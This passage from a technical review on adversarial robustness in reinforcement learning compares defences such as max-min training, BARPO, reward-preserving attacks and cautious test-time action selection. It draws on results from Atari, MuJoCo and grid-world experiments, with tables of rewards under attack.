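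Liang and colleagues also observed that a PA-ATLA agent on Walker2d had learned to hop on one leg, while a WocaR agent lowered its body. They suggest that the hopping agent may have overfitted to one attacker. This explanation fits the results under SA-RL and PA-AD, but hopping could also be a good way to stay upright.

### Ordinary changes to the picture

Korkmaz challenges robust training from a different direction, with changes that involve no attacker at all. Her definition of a damaging change does use return. A rule ξ that shifts each observation s is a high-sensitivity direction for a policy if the perceptual distance between s and s + ξ is at most ε in every state, and

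$$J_{\xi}(\pi)<\delta\,J(\pi)$$

where $J_\xi$ is the expected discounted return when the policy observes the shifted states. With δ = 0.5, the change must remove more than half of the return. This definition only sets a threshold and doesn't ask for the lowest possible return. It also assumes that return is positive. A policy with a return of −10 would meet the condition at δ = 0.5 with no change to its observations, because −10 is less than −5.

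Korkmaz tested six ordinary changes on standard agents in five Atari games. Rotations were between 1.4 and 5 degrees, and shifts were at most two pixels in either direction. None of the changes requires access to the agent's network. She compared them with the optimised Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses the network to find the nearest observation that changes the agent's action. Each cell gives the normalised impact, where 1 is the worst possible score, followed by the perceptual distance.

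| Change | BankHeist | JamesBond | Pong | Riverraid | TimePilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.98 / 0.066 | 0.45 / 0.262 | 1.00 / 0.613 | 0.93 / 0.271 | 0.57 / 0.134 |
| Brightness and contrast | 0.97 / 0.031 | 0.91 / 0.011 | 1.00 / 0.219 | 0.95 / 0.215 | 0.66 / 0.105 |
| Blur | 0.98 / 0.167 | 0.64 / 0.071 | 1.00 / 0.035 | 0.95 / 0.144 | 0.59 / 0.201 |
| Rotation | 1.00 / 0.052 | 0.64 / 0.028 | 0.99 / 0.102 | 0.94 / 0.042 | 0.58 / 0.102 |
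| Shift | 0.99 / 0.049 | 0.87 / 0.065 | 1.00 / 0.246 | 0.94 / 0.095 | 0.62 / 0.117 |
| Compression artefacts | 0.98 / 0.024 | 0.88 / 0.133 | 0.96 / 0.251 | 0.80 / 0.225 | 0.58 / 0.159 |
| Tilted perspective | 1.00 / 0.040 | 0.87 / 0.012 | 1.00 / 0.014 | 0.97 / 0.042 | 0.62 / 0.044 |

In all five games, the tilt did at least as much damage as the optimised Carlini–Wagner attack, with a smaller perceptual distance. But that attack stops at the nearest changed action, which is often nearly harmless, rather than minimising return. The table therefore shows that ordinary changes can do as much damage as a misclassification attack, but it doesn't show how they compare with PA-AD.

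Korkmaz also found that adversarially trained policies are less robust to ordinary changes than standard ones. She tested two training methods, SA-DDQN and RADIAL, which both penalise a network when an allowed perturbation could bring another action's value close to or above that of the preferred action. Neither method trains against an attacker that minimises return, so the finding applies to ATLA, PA-ATLA and WocaR only by analogy.

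The evidence is also more mixed than her conclusion suggests. With the settings from the table, nearly every change ruined the performance of all three kinds of agent in BankHeist and Pong, so there was little difference between them to compare. Blur was the main exception, and adversarial training helped against it. In BankHeist, blur had an impact of 0.003 on the SA-DDQN agent and 0.983 on the standard one.

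Korkmaz's main evidence comes from tests in which she varied the strength of each change. When she raised the brightness setting to between 3.1 and 20, the adversarially trained agent failed almost completely, while the standard agent was barely affected. She argues that optimised perturbations mostly add fine detail to a picture, so agents trained to ignore fine detail become more sensitive to coarser changes. This is plausible, but she didn't test it by training agents on the coarser changes.

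A max-min policy could fail in the same way. Its guarantee covers only perturbations within the budget, and a tilt or a large change in brightness exceeds any tight limit on how much each pixel can change. Training against a better return-minimising attacker wouldn't help unless the defender also allowed it to make such changes.

### What the worst case does to training

Even within its budget, max-min training can lower a policy's reward. In *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) compared it with standard PPO and several other defences, including their own method, BARPO. They trained 17 agents with each defence and reported the median. Each cell again gives the reward without an attack, then the lowest reward under six attacks, this time including both SA-RL and PA-AD.

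| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 3,081 / 79 | 4,662 / 336 | 5,048 / −213 | 5,381 / −3,107 |
| Max-min | 2,101 / 1,001 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 1,709 / 1,648 |
| SA-PPO | 3,518 / 1,286 | 4,875 / 997 | 4,780 / 1,443 | 5,367 / 2,355 |
| WocaR | 3,629 / 1,171 | 4,226 / 1,064 | 4,723 / 2,270 | 4,069 / 1,830 |
| BARPO | 3,684 / 1,340 | 4,732 / 2,699 | 4,837 / 3,181 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

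Max-min training raised the worst reward on all four bodies but reduced the normal reward by 32% to 72%. On Ant, the attacks reduced the agent's reward by less than 4%, mainly because its normal reward was already so low. SA-PPO, which doesn't train against a return-minimising attacker, had a higher worst reward than max-min training on three of the four bodies and a much higher normal reward on all of them. WocaR also did worse than SA-PPO on Hopper and Ant, so the advantage Liang and colleagues found doesn't hold everywhere.

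How much this training lowers normal reward seems to depend a lot on the implementation. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, plain ATLA lowered it by 14% to 30%, while ATLA with memory barely lowered it on Ant.

Li and colleagues argue that the loss comes from how policies learn. Training improves a policy in small steps and tends to stop where no small step helps. Suppose that training has to pass through three policies in order. The first earns 4 with or without an attack. The second earns 6 normally but 1 under the strongest attack, and the third earns 10 normally and 9 under the strongest attack. Standard training moves from the first policy to the second and then the third. Max-min training stays at the first because moving to the second would lower the return under attack from 4 to 1, although the third is better than the first by both measures. In a toy problem with two states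 and two actions, about a third of the starting policies got stuck at a poor solution like this.

They also argue that robustness and normal performance don't conflict in principle. If the attacker can use only false observations that leave the best action unchanged, some policy is optimal both with and without an attack. This assumption excludes cases like the grid where an exactly optimal policy kept running into a trap, because neighbouring cells there can require different actions. In such cases the defender may have to give up some normal return for robustness.

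BARPO replaces the return-minimising attacker with the maximal action difference attack, which was usually much weaker than SA-RL and PA-AD against undefended agents. The full method also mixes in standard training, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of changing the attacker. Without standard training mixed in, BARPO still beat max-min training on all four tasks. Its normal reward was 75% to 156% higher, and its worst reward was higher by 4% on Hopper, 61% on Ant, 173% on Walker2d and 209% on HalfCheetah.

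This is the strongest evidence against using the lowest return as a training target. The attack that does the most damage to a finished policy isn't necessarily the best one to train against, even if the only aim is a high return under the most damaging attack. This isn't evidence against using the lowest return as a test, and Li and colleagues rank their agents by it. SA-RL or PA-AD produced the lowest reward for the BARPO agents on three of the four bodies.

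Their theoretical support for the substitute is weaker. They prove that if an attacker lowers return by gradient steps and the action probabilities change only slightly, the loss of return is at least roughly proportional to that change. The theorem covers perturbations chosen to lower return, so it doesn't show that the perturbation that changes action probabilities most does much damage.

### Attacks that leave some return within reach

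Another option is to let the attacker lower return, but limit by how much. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* motivates this with the example of an agent crossing a narrow bridge. If the attacker hides everything during the crossing, the agent won't get across even with unlimited training, and it learns nothing useful. In open terrain, the same perturbation might be harmless.

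An attack ξ is α-reward-preserving if, for every state and action,

$$Q^{*}_{\xi}(s,a)\ge Q^{*}_{\mathrm{worst}}(s,a)+\alpha\left[Q^{*}(s,a)-Q^{*}_{\mathrm{worst}}(s,a)\right]$$

Here $Q^{*}$ is the best value attainable without an attack, $Q^{*}_{\xi}$ the best attainable by an agent that has adapted to ξ, and $Q^{*}_{\mathrm{worst}}$ the best attainable under the worst attack. If $Q^{*}$ is 100 and $Q^{*}_{\mathrm{worst}}$ is 20, an attack with α = 0.6 must leave a value of at least 68 attainable. The agent in training may earn far less than that, because the condition only ensures that a policy this good exists for it to learn.

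The choice of α also determines how cautious the agent becomes. Roughly, it gives up normal return only when doing so raises the worst-case return by more than α/(1 − α) times the loss. For example, a detour that lowers normal return by 10 points has to raise the worst-case return by more than 15 points if α = 0.6, but only by about 4 if α = 0.3.

Nobody can compute these values exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates them with a slightly older copy of the agent. A one-step gradient attack sets the direction of each perturbation. A learned critic then estimates the return at 40 possible sizes, and the method finds the largest size that preserves enough of the return. The size it uses is random and averages about a fifth of that limit, though it occasionally exceeds it.

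The experiments fine-tuned a SAC agent on HalfCheetah for 30 million steps. Agents trained with a fixed perturbation size were robust mainly to perturbations of about that size, while agents trained with random sizes were robust to a wider range. In the main comparison, the reward-preserving agent with α = 0.6 did better than both, without an attack and at every perturbation size tested. In some other comparisons, agents trained with a fixed size did slightly better than the reward-preserving agent at that size.

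So training seems to help when the attacks still let the policy earn some return, although the evidence comes from one simulated body and three training runs per setting. The tests used random noise and one-step gradient attacks. SA-RL and PA-AD might reveal weaknesses that these attacks miss, as PA-AD did with ATLA.

### Choosing cautiously at test time

All of these defences try to build robustness into the policy during training. Venkatesh and colleagues asked whether training is the right place for it. They studied a method by Sun and Zheng in which the agent keeps a list of the states it could really be in, given what it has observed and done. It then picks the action with the best worst-case value over that list:

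$$a=\arg\max_{a}\ \min_{m\in M}Q(m,a)$$

where M is the list of possible states.

This rule protects the agent from the false report in the grid with gold and a bomb. The agent is in the cell left of the bomb, and the attacker reports the cell above the agent. At the start of an episode, the true cell could be the reported one or any of its four neighbours. Going right has a value of −10 if the agent is left of the bomb. Going up has a value of at least 6 from all five cells, so the agent goes up and avoids the bomb.

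The original method uses this worst-case reasoning twice, when learning action values and when choosing actions after training. Venkatesh and colleagues separated the two. Their variant, PB-GT, collects its training data under attack with the cautious rule but learns ordinary action values. They then tested both sets of learned values with both ways of choosing actions. The greedy rule trusts the observation and takes the action with the highest value. These are average returns on the five-by-five grid over 500 training runs:

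| Learned values | Rule for choosing actions | No attack | Attackers trained against that rule | Worst of 22 conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Greedy | 7 | −612 | −969 |
| PB-GT | Greedy | 7 | −564 | −950 |
| PB-GT | Cautious | −732 | −611 | −848 |
| Pessimistic | Greedy | −15 | −690 | −976 |
| Pessimistic | Cautious | −687 | −435 | −744 |

The 22 conditions are 21 trained attackers and one condition with no attack. PB-GT with the greedy rule did about as well as standard Q-learning, so training under attack did almost nothing by itself. Pessimistic values didn't help with the greedy rule either. The cautious rule improved the worst result for both sets of values, and pessimistic values added a further gain when the agent used the cautious rule.

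PB-GT's learning target never penalises vulnerability, so the attacks affected only which states the agent visited, and this result doesn't directly test max-min training. It does show that experience of value-lowering attacks isn't enough to make a policy robust when the agent still treats each observation as accurate.

The cautious rule greatly lowered returns on this grid. With no attacker present, about 70% of the episodes with pessimistic values ran for the full 1,000 steps, because the agent usually still considered three or four cells possible and avoided any move that might be bad from one of them. In 268 of the 500 runs, this agent did worse with no attack than against any of the 21 attackers. Every attacker could have matched that result by reporting the true cell, so even on a grid with 25 cells, trained attackers can leave the return well above the lowest they could achieve.

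The cautious rule reduced return without an attack much less in the continuous version of the grid. Over five training runs, it raised PB-GT's return under trained attackers from −17.6 to 2.3 and lowered its return without an attack only from 4.6 to 4.4. Pessimistic values added no measurable benefit. In CartPole, the rule worked even on a standard network with no robust training. That network kept the full 500 points under both random noise and a random search for damaging observations, compared with about 300 points under the greedy rule.

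These two experiments gave the agent the true equations of motion, which it needs to update its list of possible states. The search also takes time. In CartPole, the agent checks 16 possible states at every step (two values for each of four numbers) and takes about 34 times as long as a standard agent to decide. Checking two values for each of Ant's 111 numbers would mean checking more than 10³³ possible states at every step.
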